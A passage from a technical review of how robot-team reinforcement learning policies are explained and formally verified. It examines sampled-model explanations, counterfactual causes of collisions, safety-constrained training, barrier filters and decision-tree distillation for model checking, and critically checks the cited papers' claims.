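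The formula refers to a model that is much simpler than the policy. To build this model, the researchers use a method from the earlier *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They run the policy many times and record only which robot has completed which task. These records supply the model's states and the frequency of each transition between them. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then searches the model for a run that fits the formula. If it finds one, the user gets the answer "yes".

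If the model doesn't contain the behaviour in the question, the sample may have missed it. The program therefore runs the policy again from the states that match most of the question and have the fewest samples so far, adds the new transitions to the model and repeats the check. If the behaviour is still missing, the program looks for the reasons.

Suppose that the user wants robots I and II to remove the obstacle first, then robot I to rescue the victim alone, and robots II and III to fight the fire last:

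1. The program finds the first task that fails, which is removing the obstacle.
2. It divides the model's states into those in which the robots have just completed that task and all the others, and computes the shortest condition that separates them. Here, the condition includes that robots II and III have already fought the fire.
3. It puts the condition into a sentence template: the robots cannot remove the obstacle because they must fight the fire first.
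4. It corrects the question by moving the fire to the front, and checks it again. Now the rescue fails, because robot I needs help from robot III.
5. It corrects that too. PRISM finds a matching run, and the user receives both reasons.

Checking possible sequences took between 0.8 and 24 seconds in four simulated environments. Checking impossible ones took longer, up to 127 seconds for a team of nine robots.

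Boggess and colleagues then showed 88 people a plan that the robots couldn't carry out, along with an explanation, and asked whether another plan would work. Participants answered an average of 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 with those from an older single-robot method that the researchers had adapted for teams. The adapted method reported only the first failure and sometimes missed that robots had to cooperate, so it left out information that some of the questions required. Picking yes or no at random would have produced an average of 2 correct answers, so the older explanations must have either misled people or led them to choose the third option, "not sure". The study shows that listing every failure helps, but it didn't test how well people would do without any explanation.

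Participants also rated the new explanations as more satisfying and more useful for answering the questions, but not as significantly better for judging how reliable or trustworthy the robots were. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to the explanations' content, which is mostly about the order in which tasks must be done.

The 2023 method assumes that one central policy observes everything and controls the whole team. If each robot acts on its own observations and they share no clock, it may be unclear which of two robots finished first. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, therefore diagram each run with arrows only between tasks whose order is certain. The resulting explanations distinguish what must happen from what may have to happen, as in "task A must be completed. Additionally, task B may need to be completed."

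In a study with 21 people, these explanations led to more correct predictions than explanations assembled from each robot's record separately. This time participants also rated the explanations significantly higher for reliability and trust. But the scenario had only four robots and four tasks. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the explanation of when robots complete a task contained 153 conditions, all of them "may" conditions.

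### Explaining a violation

When a model checker finds that a system can break its specification, it returns a counterexample, which is a run of the model that leads to the violation. Engineers can replay this run step by step, much as they did with the game that the toy Pong tree could lose. Suppose that a model checker examines the empty-door rule with three robots and returns this run:

1. Robot 3 is in the doorway, robot 1 is waiting, and robot 2 is approaching.
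2. Robot 3 is still in the doorway, and robot 2 is now waiting as well.
3. Robot 3 has left. Robots 1 and 2 both observe an empty doorway.
4. Robots 1 and 2 are both in the doorway.

Real counterexamples can be far longer. *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (Caltais, Guetlein and Leue, 2019) notes that they often contain many events unrelated to the violation. Causal analysis tries to separate these from the events that caused it.

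Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions*, use an idea from philosophy that an event caused the violation if the violation doesn't occur in the most similar runs without that event. Without robot 3, robot 1 would have entered the doorway at the second step and left by the third, and robot 2 would have followed it safely. Robot 3 is therefore one of the causes of the collision, even though it had already left. If a fourth robot had driven through a minute earlier, the collision would still have happened without it, so the explanation could leave it out.

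Whether robot 3 counts as a cause depends on how the engineer measures similarity between runs. Suppose the measure treats a run in which robot 3 is absent and robot 1 arrives one step later as equally similar to the actual run. In that run, robots 1 and 2 arrive together and collide without robot 3, so robot 3 no longer counts as a cause.

The test also fails when there are two sufficient causes. If an attendant had held robot 1 back during the same steps, removing only robot 3 or only the attendant would not prevent the collision, so neither would count as a cause. For such cases, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) describes setting one factor aside and checking whether the outcome then depends on the other.

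Some violations don't occur at any single moment. For example, if the doorway rule has no numbers to break ties, two robots can wait for each other forever. Engineers call the counterexample lasso-shaped because it is a run that leads into an endless loop. Caltais and colleagues extend causal analysis to such cases, building on earlier work that examined all the runs that violate a specification instead of just one.

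None of this would show an engineer that the empty-door rule lacks a tie-break. Every run in the model follows the same rule, so comparing runs can only trace an outcome to the circumstances, such as who arrived when. To find the fault in the rule, the engineer has to change the rule and check the new model.

If the proof succeeds, there is no counterexample, and the model checker may return only "true", which can be misleading. For example, if a mistake in the model prevents two robots from ever waiting at the same time, the specification "if both robots are waiting, only robot 1 enters next" holds regardless of what follows the comma. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* calls this vacuity and describes the check for it as standard in industrial tools. The check at least shows an engineer whether each part of the specification affected the result.

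### When the model leaves something out

A proof and an explanation derived from the same model can't contradict each other, but both can be wrong, so their consistency isn't evidence that the model is correct.

The grid is the main simplification behind the pictures. Almagor and Lahijanian applied their method to three simulated robots that moved continuously, and divided the same floor into a grid using three different cell sizes in turn. With cells 2 units wide, the plan with the fewest pictures needed three and had a length of 40. With cells 0.5 units wide, it needed two and had a length of 25.5, partly because the finer grid had room for a narrow corridor. A supervisor who asked why no robot used that corridor in the coarse-grid plan would be told that it was blocked, even though it is open in the actual building.

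The simplification is more serious in the answers about learned policies, because Boggess and colleagues build their model from samples rather than a description of how the robots work. Suppose a robot cleans the kitchen, office and then lobby in one run, and the office, kitchen and then yard in another. After two tasks, both runs are in the state "kitchen and office done", so the model also contains the sequence kitchen, office, yard. If the robot always goes from the office to the lobby or from the kitchen to the yard for its third task, this sequence never happens, but the program will report that it can. Boggess and colleagues state that a "yes" is always correct because every transition in the model comes from a real sample. They overlook that the transitions may come from different runs.

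A "no" is uncertain for a different reason, which they acknowledge. It means only that the behaviour didn't occur in the samples. The experiments in the 2025 paper use 100 runs for each environment, so a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs has about a 90 per cent chance of never appearing. Missing it is a small flaw in a description of typical behaviour, but a more serious one in a safety guarantee, which is mostly about rare events.

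The word "must" in these explanations is also stronger than the evidence supports. If the robots fought the fire before removing the obstacle in every sampled run, the program reports that they must fight the fire first. The fire may block the way to the obstacle, or the robots may have learned to go to the fire first just because it was closer during training. The program would produce the same sentence in both cases, but a user needs to know which is true to tell whether she can change the order.

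The argument that the proof and the explanation cannot disagree therefore applies fully only if engineers have proved the guarantee on the same model and the model covers everything the policy can do. The sampled models don't meet this condition. They are useful for predicting what a team usually does, but their answers can't serve as part of a safety proof.

### Why this plan and not another

Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, interviewed four experts on planning for warehouses, mines and computer games, and sent questionnaires to ten. The experts wanted to know why a robot takes one path instead of another, why congestion occurs, and why the planner takes so long. Whether a plan is free of collisions was only one of their many questions. The researchers found that published methods address a small share of them.

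A prototype answers the question "why this path and not that one?" by forcing the robot onto the path the user expected, planning again for the whole team and comparing the costs of the two plans. It reports either that the other path has a higher cost or that the costs are equal and the planner chose by chance.

On the 5 by 5 grid, a supervisor might ask why robot B waits rather than robot A. The robots' combined travel time in the plan is ten steps, and it would still be ten if A waited two steps instead. The planner could have chosen either option, but the two pictures don't show this.

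She might also ask why B waits for two steps. Waiting one step would be enough, because A would be in the centre at step 2 and B at step 3. The total would fall to nine steps, and the plan would still need two pictures. Perhaps an engineer wanted a safety margin, or the planner doesn't look for the best plan. The pictures are equally good evidence of safety whichever reason is right.

Comparing costs works well for explaining the path of a planner that chose it that way, but a neural network may have chosen it for another reason. If a learned policy avoids a corridor because of the yellow tape on its floor, the prototype's answer that the corridor would take longer may be true, but it isn't a faithful explanation.

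Planners that search for plans with few pictures make the question even harder to answer. A robot may take a long detour only because its direct route would have required another picture. The pictures show the supervisor that the detour is safe, but not that the planner chose it so there would be fewer pictures to check.

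## Training one policy for both

A planner that searches for plans with few pictures optimizes partly for explainability. Some researchers do the same with learned policies by writing both explainability and safety into the training objective, the formula that determines which changes to a policy count as improvements.

A policy can stay dangerous behind a filter, as it did in Phan and colleagues' pendulum test. In *Quantum Computing and Neuromorphic Computing for Safe, Reliable, and explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Taghavi and Farnoosh (2024) make a similar complaint about explanations, arguing that most methods for explaining MARL are applied after training and have no influence on it. They want agents that are "intrinsically safe-by-design".

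They give a safety limit and an explainability penalty as separate formulas, which combine into one objective:

maximise E[R] − λ D(π ‖ π_ref), subject to P(violation) ≤ δ

E[R] is the expected reward, π is the policy being trained and δ is the permitted risk. The reference policy π_ref is one that people can read, such as a set of rules. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy's action probabilities are from the reference's. It is zero if they match. The weight λ sets how large the penalty is for departing from the reference.

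### Ten drones in a simulated forest

In Taghavi and Farnoosh's design, each drone's policy uses a quantum circuit to pick an abstract plan and a spiking neural network to turn that plan into an action. Each neuron in a spiking network adds up its inputs over time and sends a pulse when the total crosses a threshold.

The whole experiment ran on ordinary computers, which simulated the quantum circuit. The circuit has six qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, so measuring it gives one of 64 results. A short table could hold the probabilities of all 64, so the experiment can't show that quantum hardware would help.

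Ten drones had to cover a forest of 40 by 40 by 10 cells that contained moving obstacles. Each drone sensed only what was within three cells of it, and could hover, move, land or evade. The simulator recorded a violation when a drone approached a no-fly zone or flew too fast. The researchers set δ to 0.02 and λ to 0.1, and trained the drones for 200 episodes.

Taghavi and Farnoosh report that violations fell to near zero after 80 episodes and that the circuit's choices moved steadily closer to the reference. Their system also explored more varied actions than four other methods and earned significantly more reward, but they report no significance test for safety. One of the four methods used a spiking network without a quantum circuit, and they say it also performed well on safety, so the circuit may have contributed little to the system's safety.

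### What a 2 per cent limit permits

One of the paper's formulas requires every step of a run to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. That would be useful, but the experiment uses δ as the maximum average violation rate, which is a much weaker guarantee.

The paper plots the drones' paths over 50 steps. If each step independently has a 2 per cent chance of a violation, the probability that a run of that length has none is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. The average would be the same if every run contained exactly one violation, but then no run would be free of violations. It would also be the same if the drones committed violations at every step of two runs in a hundred and never in the others, and then 98 per cent of runs would be free of violations. Somebody who knows only the average can't tell which of these patterns to expect from the next flight.

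*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its limit on expected cost does not guarantee safety in every run. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can stay within its safety budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions, so it adds a check on each action during operation.

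A strict enough limit on the average violation rate can also limit the chance of any violation during a run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets this limit by dividing the permitted risk by the number of steps. An average rate of no more than 0.04 per cent per step keeps the chance of any violation in 50 steps below 2 per cent. This limit is sufficient but not necessary, so it can make the policy more cautious than it has to be.

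Writing a limit into an objective doesn't ensure that the trained policy meets it. Engineers commonly add a penalty for violations and raise its weight while the violation rate is too high. Taghavi and Farnoosh's algorithm takes δ as an input but never uses it to update the policy. They mention a safety penalty in the reward, so training discourages violations, but no step of the algorithm responds when the rate exceeds 2 per cent.

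### How much closeness to a readable policy is worth

Staying close to a reference that is both readable and safe sounds like a way to get both properties at once. But suppose that the learned policy diverges from the reference by 0.02 nats per step on average. Over 50 steps this adds up to 1 nat. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the two policies:

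difference ≤ √(D/2) = √(1/2) ≈ 0.71

If the reference breaks the specification in one run in a thousand, this bound allows the learned policy to break it in up to 71 per cent of runs. A sharper calculation for that reference lowers the limit to about 22 per cent, which is still 220 times the reference's rate.

Closeness does give a guarantee if the reference never takes an unsafe action. The divergence is infinite if the learned policy gives any probability to an action the reference rules out, so a finite divergence excludes all such actions. The reference then acts as a shield, and the guarantee comes from the actions it forbids. Taghavi and Farnoosh say their circuit gives infeasible actions zero probability, but the circuit only picks the plan, and the spiking network could carry out a permitted plan with an unsafe action. Their curve of falling divergence has the same limitation, because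 it compares the reference with the circuit's plans, not with the drones' actions.

Being close to a readable policy doesn't make a policy readable either. Suppose the reference policy is the priority rule for the doorway, and it gives a robot that should wait a 0.1 per cent chance of entering. The learned policy follows the rule everywhere else but always enters in this situation, which arises once in a thousand steps. The divergence at that step is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, but the average is only 0.007 nats per step, about a third of the 0.02 nats assumed above. With λ = 0.1, the penalty for entering is 0.69 units of reward, so training will still favour entering if getting through sooner earns more than that. An engineer who has read the priority rule would predict this robot's action correctly 999 times in a thousand, but would wrongly expect it to wait at the step where it collides.

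### Proofs and explanations that the paper only mentions

One caption in the paper describes a module that filters actions for safety. In the algorithm, though, the drones act first, and the program then checks the result and flags any violation. The flag can improve later training but can't prevent the violation. The paper also credits the drop in violations to inhibitory neurons that are supposed to block unsafe actions, but it reports no run with only those neurons switched off.

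Taghavi and Farnoosh also mention safety proofs that use Lyapunov functions. Such a function works like energy in a system with friction. If engineers can show that it never increases, the system can't leave a region around its resting point. The paper contains neither the function nor the proof. Taghavi and Farnoosh claim the proofs only for deterministic environments, but their simulated forest has random obstacles. They also claim early on to achieve formal verification, but later list probabilistic model checking as future work.

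The evidence for explainability is even weaker. The main measure is spike entropy, which measures how varied the network's pulses are. The paper treats high entropy as a sign of healthy exploration, and elsewhere as an interpretable indicator of how confident a decision is. An investigator couldn't work out why a drone turned left from one number per episode. A full log of the pulses would be an exact record, but pulses from 128 neurons are about as hard to read as the weights of an ordinary network. The paper also describes graphs that trace observations to actions, which might help, but its results don't include one. The researchers didn't test any of these explanations on people.

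These gaps are a reason to doubt this architecture, not the idea of training for safety, for which there is much better evidence.

### Giving the filter less to do

Defenders of safety training can accept that the guarantee should come from a filter and still argue that training improves the whole system. A safer policy triggers fewer interventions that disrupt the mission, and it does less damage if the filter fails.

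Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested this on a single simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. During training, a barrier filter corrected the robot's actions, and a barrier reward penalised the policy for proposing actions that broke the barrier condition or that the filter had to change. The researchers then ran the policies in 1,000 random environments, with and without the filter:

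| Training | Success with filter (%) | Success without filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | – | 51.4 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9 |
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |

The researchers conclude that a policy trained with both the filter and the reward "internalizes" safety. They ran such policies without a filter on a humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. But in simulation, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. Most of the benefit came from the reward. A policy trained with the filter alone did worse without it than one trained with no safety measures.

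Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin explain why in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026). If a robot proposes to drive into a wall and the filter stops it, the learning algorithm observes a harmless outcome and may give the dangerous proposal a high value. In their hardest setting, robots trained with the filter using a standard algorithm collided in 98 per cent of episodes when run without it.

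In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) trained a team of vehicles at a simulated intersection with a reward calculated from barrier values. They measured how strongly a filter would have had to correct the resulting policy, without applying the corrections. The average correction was 1.3 per cent, compared with 10.0 per cent for a policy trained with a reward based on distance and 1.9 per cent for one based on time to collision. These averages don't show how often the policy needs correction, and the paper claims no guarantee for the policy.

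Xu and colleagues did count interventions. The further training, which penalised every correction, cut the share of changed actions from 13.7 to 6.1 per cent and made switches to backup braking about 13 times rarer. It also reduced the collision rate when the cars drove without the filter, from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. At that rate, unfiltered cars would still have collided several times over the 115 km that the filtered cars drove at the German roundabout without a collision.

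In the same study, policies trained with a barrier reward but without a filter collided more often on unfamiliar roads, at 0.59 times per kilometre compared with 0.05 on the map used in training.

### A guarantee for the trained network

Gadipudi and colleagues make the strongest case for deploying a policy without a filter. They train their policies on the corrected actions that the robots carried out, not the uncorrected ones. They also generate artificial states just short of a collision and train the policies to imitate the filter's actions in those states.

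Robots using the new method and local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, 600 of which had only one robot. In the episodes with three robots, those using a team version of CBF-RL collided in 5 to 44 per cent of cases, depending on the setting. Robots using the new method without the artificial states collided in 8 per cent of episodes in the hardest setting. Small drones completed 17 of 18 real flights without contact, although a motion-capture system supplied their positions.

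Gadipudi and colleagues also prove something about the network itself. Let h be the distance in metres that two robots have left before they reach their safety margin. A barrier filter would limit how fast h may shrink to γh. Suppose that the network exceeds this limit by at most ν:

dh/dt ≥ −γh − ν

Once h has fallen to −ν/γ, the right-hand side is zero and h can't fall any further, so small errors in the network don't add up over time. With γ = 1 per second and ν = 0.05 m/s, the robots enter the safety margin by at most 5 cm. If the margin is 10 cm wide, they never touch.

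This guarantee requires a limit on ν in every state the robots reach, which is hard to establish for a network. The researchers therefore also derive a collision probability from the average error in training. For one pair of robots at one step, it is at most

C × (mean of ν²) / (γρ)²

where ρ is the width of the margin and C limits how much more often the robots visit any group of states in operation than training sampled it. Take a margin of 10 cm, a typical error of 0.001 m/s and C = 10. The bound is then 0.1 per cent per step. At 20 steps per second, the bound for a whole run reaches 100 per cent after 50 seconds and is useless from then on.

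The proof of this bound also assumes that robots can change speed instantly. For robots with momentum, including the drones, the researchers rely on tests. None of these barrier studies was designed to make the policy understandable, so they support only the safety half of the claim that one policy can be trained for both safety and interpretability.

### What a paper claiming both should show

For safety, such a paper should state whether its limit applies to each action, each run or only the average, and whether the proof covers the trained policy or a filter that stays in place. If it relies on tests, they should include unfamiliar surroundings and enough runs to support the claim. Researchers need 149 runs without a violation to claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2 per cent of runs contain one, and 2,995 to claim the same for fewer than one run in a thousand.

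For interpretability, the researchers should publish the reference policy and report how often the trained policy departs from it in dangerous states as well as on average. They should test any explanations they offer by changing the stated cause and checking whether the action changes too. They should also ask people to predict the agents' actions or to find a fault planted in the policy.

Training the policy without each term in turn would show what that term contributes, and whether staying close to the reference makes the team safer or less safe. Researchers would have to repeat these tests whenever they retrain the policy, because both properties depend on the network's weights.

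## Does a proof about a readable copy hold for the original network?

A proof about a decision tree copied from a network may not hold for the network, because the two can behave differently. Engineers could make such a copy each time they retrain the network, have a computer check it, and keep using the network. They would lose no performance and would have a readable tree with a proof about it. VIPER and MAVIPER produce such trees, but VIPER's proofs are about trees that replace the network. In toy Pong, the copy had a fault that the network lacked. The opposite case is more dangerous, because a proof about a safe copy would create false confidence in an unsafe network.

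In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tested this approach on simulated drones. Teams of three, five or seven drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three fixed targets. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 messages to drones within 8 cells. An episode ends after 200 steps or when the team has captured all three targets.

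### From the network to a model

The method has four stages:

1. **Features.** A drone's raw observation consists of 14 numbers. The researchers compute 50 more meaningful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest target, the messages received and the time left.
2. **Distillation.** For each drone, a standard algorithm fits a decision tree to 100,000 recorded decisions of the network.
3. **Translation.** A program turns each tree into a model for the model checker PRISM, in which every state leads to the next with a known probability. The model uses only whole numbers, so the test "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12".
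4. **Pairwise checking.** PRISM computes the probability of a collision for each pair of drones, and the researchers add these probabilities up.

How closely a tree copies the network depends on the features it uses and the form of the agents' messages. Trees that used all the features matched 97.9 per cent of the network's decisions, compared with 78.2 per cent for trees that used only the raw observations. Two other kinds of network, whose messages are lists of continuous numbers, performed about as well at the task, but trees matched only 84.7 and 86.3 per cent of their decisions. Engineers can therefore make a network easier to copy by choosing how its agents communicate.

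| Drones | Fidelity (%) | States in the model | Total checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.2 | 142,000 | 18 min |
| 5 | 97.9 | 1.28 million | 52 min |
| 7 | 96.8 | 9.87 million | 3 h 46 min |

With five drones, each tree has about 1,800 tests and as many leaves, which makes it hard to read. For audits, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the 8-to-15-node parts that lead to collision-prone leaves. Such an extract accurately explains what the tree does, but it explains the network only if the network chose the action for the same reason, and fidelity doesn't measure whether it did.

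### What the model and the simulations showed

For five drones, PRISM found that the model met 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and published the results for six properties:

| Property | Required (%) | Model of the trees (%) | Networks in simulation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | at most 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
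| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| All drones keep the minimum separation | at least 95 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| The team captures at least one target | at least 95 | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| The team captures all targets | at least 50 | 43.8 | 48.2 |
| The drones coordinate a capture | at least 75 | 82.4 | 86.1 |

The paper concludes that safety transfers from the trees to the networks, but it compares only three of the five safety properties, leaving out deadlock and whether the drones stay in radio contact. It states that the safety differences lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but all three are larger than the margins printed beside them, and the difference in separation is about twice its margin. This discrepancy matters little here, because the networks were safer than the model predicted on all three properties.

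The count of 16 properties is less reliable. One property requires the team to capture at least three targets in 70 per cent of episodes, and the model reportedly met it. Another requires the team to capture all targets within 200 steps, and the model did so in only 43.8 per cent of episodes. There are only three targets and every episode ends by step 200, so the two properties appear to describe the same event. At least one result must be wrong unless the paper's definitions leave something out.

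### Why 97.9 per cent fidelity proves almost nothing

Farooq and Iqbal give a formula that limits how much more dangerous the network can be than the tree:

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H × ε

In the formula, H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the share of decisions on which the tree and the network differ. If both start in the same state, they pass through the same states as long as they choose the same actions. The network can therefore have a collision that the tree avoids only if they differ at some step, and the chance of that in H steps is at most H × ε.

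With 200 steps and a fidelity of 97.9 per cent, the limit is

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2

A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so this limit contains no information, and the researchers themselves call it vacuous. To bring the limit below 1 per cent, ε would have to be below 0.000035, which means a fidelity above 99.9965 per cent. The deepest trees they tried, with up to 20 tests on a path, reached 98.3 per cent.

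Even these numbers are too favourable. The study measures fidelity separately for each drone, but one drone acting differently is enough to change the team's state. If the trees of five drones each differ from their networks on 2.1 per cent of decisions, the team's actions can differ at up to 10.5 per cent of steps. The limit then rises to 21, and the fidelity each drone needs to bring it below 1 per cent rises to 99.9993 per cent.

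To demonstrate even the lower fidelity of 99.9965 per cent, the researchers would also have to compare about 86,000 independent decisions without finding a single difference, but their validation set contains only 20,000.

A small disagreement between the tree and the network can hide a serious fault, so the formula is not too pessimistic. Suppose the network steers a drone into its neighbour whenever it receives one particular message, which happens once in 5,000 decisions. A tree that ignores the message loses only 0.02 percentage points of fidelity. Five drones together make 1,000 decisions in a full-length episode, so about 18 per cent of those episodes would contain the fault. A model checker run on the tree would never find the fault, because the tree doesn't contain it.

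### Where the tree and the network differ

Farooq and Iqbal argue that their networks are much safer than the formula allows because most differences occur where they do little harm. Of the differences, 68 per cent occur when a drone has at least three others within radio range, and only 7 per cent when another drone is within two cells. This would explain why the results for collisions match better than those for capturing all targets.

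The argument is plausible but incomplete, because drones rarely come that close to each other. The tree differs from the network in 2.1 per cent of decisions, and 7 per cent of those differences occur near another drone, which is about 0.15 per cent of all decisions. If drones are that close in 2 per cent of their decisions, the tree differs from the network in about 7 per cent of these dangerous situations, more than three times its average rate. The paper doesn't report how often drones are that close, so readers can't calculate the actual rate.

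In a full-length episode with five drones, the trees and networks differ about 21 times on average, and one or two of those differences occur within two cells of another drone. Most must be harmless, since the networks collided in only 0.2 per cent of episodes. But the evidence for that comes from running the networks, not from the proof about the trees.

### Adding up the risk of each pair

A joint model of the whole team would be too large, so the researchers check two drones at a time. Five drones form 10 pairs and seven form 21. If the collision probability for each pair is correct, the probability that at least one pair collides is at most the sum of these probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. The sum may be too high because it counts an episode with two colliding pairs twice.

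Those probabilities depend on the other drones, whose positions and messages influence the pair. The model therefore replaces the others with statistics from 1,000 further episodes. It sorts situations into 48 types by grid region, number of neighbours and their distance, and records how drones behave in each. A typical type has 87 samples. If drones make a certain move once in a hundred situations of that type, there is a 42 per cent chance that the samples don't contain it. The model partly compensates by giving unseen moves a small probability in types with few samples.

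They also try to show that errors in these statistics can't push the total above the limit. Using only half of the data changed the collision probability by 0.08 percentage points. They treat this as the largest possible error for one pair and multiply it by 21 pairs, which gives 1.68 points. That error alone exceeds the 1% limit, and adding it to the 0.41% computed for seven drones gives about 2.1%, but the paper says that the total would still be "well below the 1% safety threshold".

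The real error is probably smaller, because the 0.08 points were a change in the total for all 10 pairs. Spread evenly, that is 0.008 points per pair, and 21 such errors would raise the total for seven drones only to about 0.58 per cent. But halving the data once doesn't establish the largest possible error, and errors for different pairs may have cancelled out in the total.

Two direct comparisons show more convincingly that adding the collision probabilities for each pair of drones gives a total close to the true one for these teams on this grid. For three drones, the sum was 0.12 per cent, and a model of the whole team gave 0.10 per cent. For seven drones, the sum was 0.41 per cent, and drones controlled by the networks collided in 0.38 per cent of simulated episodes.

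The model is also built on the assumption that when the network departs from the tree's action, it is equally likely to take any of the other four. On average, the network agreed with a leaf's action in 94 per cent of held-out cases. For a leaf with that average rate, the model gives each alternative a probability of 1.5 per cent. If the network's departures all go towards a neighbouring drone, the true probability of that move is 6 per cent, four times as high. Farooq and Iqbal state that they don't claim this part of the model is conservative.

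### Where the 1 per cent limit comes from

The paper bases its safety limits on aviation standards. It says that a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires the probability that drones lose their required separation to be below 1 per cent. The current edition, *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), contains no such limit. It gives non-binding advice on how pilots can spot and avoid other aircraft, and its one paragraph about drones advises pilots to watch out for them. Farooq and Iqbal cite the 1983 edition, which is unlikely to contain a drone standard.

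*Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), from the international standards organisation ASTM, is more relevant. It sets limits for encounters between small drones and crewed aircraft, but leaves limits for encounters between two drones to future work. The 1 per cent limit is therefore best understood as the researchers' own choice.

The limit also applies to each episode separately. A team with a 0.3 per cent chance of a collision in each episode has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one collision over a hundred episodes. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how heavy the drones are and what they fly over.

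The results also depend on where the drones start. Farooq and Iqbal place them uniformly at random, and warn that clustered starts or starts near the boundary could be less safe. Their description of the random starts seems incomplete. If five drones start in random different cells, there is about a 17 per cent chance that two are in neighbouring cells, counting diagonals. Such a start would immediately violate a minimum separation of two cells, the paper's example value, yet the drones reportedly kept their separation in over 97 per cent of episodes. Perhaps the program spaced out the starts, or the 97 per cent figure is for a single pair.

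### What the researchers claim, and what they could claim

Farooq and Iqbal are more careful in their discussion than in their title. They write that they verify "a probabilistic abstraction, not neural policies directly", and name three approximations: the copying, the random errors at the leaves and the statistics about other drones. They don't claim that their bounds are conservative, and they rely on the simulations to connect the trees to the networks.

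But the simulations support a claim about the networks that doesn't depend on the trees. They produced about 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes, a rate of 0.2 per cent. If the episodes are independent, the true rate is below about 0.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which is within the 1 per cent limit. This result depends on the same grid and starts as the proof, but not on its three approximations.

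The trees are still useful for looking for faults. A model checker can return the exact path to a collision, and engineers can change the starting positions in the model and check it again without making new copies. Any fault found this way has to be replayed on the network, and a clean result for the tree doesn't show that the network has no faults.

### Ways to close the gap

The simplest remedy is to have the trees control the drones, so that no proof has to transfer to the networks. Performance would fall modestly. According to the model, the trees capture all targets in 43.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 48.2 per cent for the networks, so the team would lose about one successful mission in eleven. Engineers would have to collect new statistics from drones controlled by trees, because trees may behave differently around one another. They would also need a separate way to compose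 messages, since the trees as described only choose movements.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, show how to support such a replacement with a guarantee when the exact equations for the environment are unknown. They learn a simplified model of the environment together with a simplified policy, and use samples to measure how much the model's predictions differ from what happens. From this they derive a limit, valid with high probability, on the error in results computed in the model. The limit applies to the simplified policy, so that is the one to deploy. Their method covers one agent and gives less weight to events further in the future.

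Farooq and Iqbal prefer interval models, which give each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. PRISM would then compute the worst case over all the ranges. The researchers estimate that the ranges would be 3 to 5 percentage points wide and would raise the collision bound from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent, still below the 1 per cent limit. But with 87 samples, the 99 per cent intervals they propose can't be that narrow. The interval runs from 0 to 5.9 per cent even for a move that never occurred in the samples, and it is almost 30 points wide for a move that occurred half the time. Without more data, the bound could therefore easily exceed 1 per cent.

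Intervals for the other drones wouldn't cover the copying error either. The same technique could, in principle, bound how often the network departs from each leaf's action. But 20,000 validation samples spread over 1,801 leaves give only about 11 per leaf, and even if the network matched a leaf's action on all 11, it could still differ in 38 per cent of cases. A simulator can easily produce more samples, so this is worth trying.

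Farooq and Iqbal also recommend monitoring the drones during flight. A filter that stops dangerous moves would catch the network's departures from the tree, but the guarantee would then come from the filter, and the proof about the tree would add little. If the tree itself were the monitor, and its action replaced the network's whenever the two differed, the tree would in effect be controlling the drones.

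### Checking the network without a copy

Researchers can also avoid the problem by querying the original network in every reachable state. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) does this for teams with COOL-MC, a tool that Farooq and Iqbal describe as limited to single agents. Starting from the initial state, the tool queries the network of the agent whose turn it is, adds the states that its action can lead to, and repeats this until it finds no new states. Because the check uses the original networks, copying cannot introduce errors.

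In one test, three agents collected coins on a 4-by-4 grid. The model had 199 states, and the tool took 47 seconds to find that the agents collided with probability 0.36. Gross wanted to test the method and did not try to train good policies. Gross's agents take turns, observe everything and have no memory. Farooq and Iqbal's drones move at the same time, observe only their surroundings and use recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step. This memory consists of continuous numbers, so the number of states to query could be practically unlimited.

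*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers networks with memory and extends the check to cooperative teams. It checks each agent separately and counts a team as free of violations if every agent meets its own requirement. That works for a rule such as "never leave the field", but it would miss the collision at the doorway, where both robots obeyed the empty-door rule.

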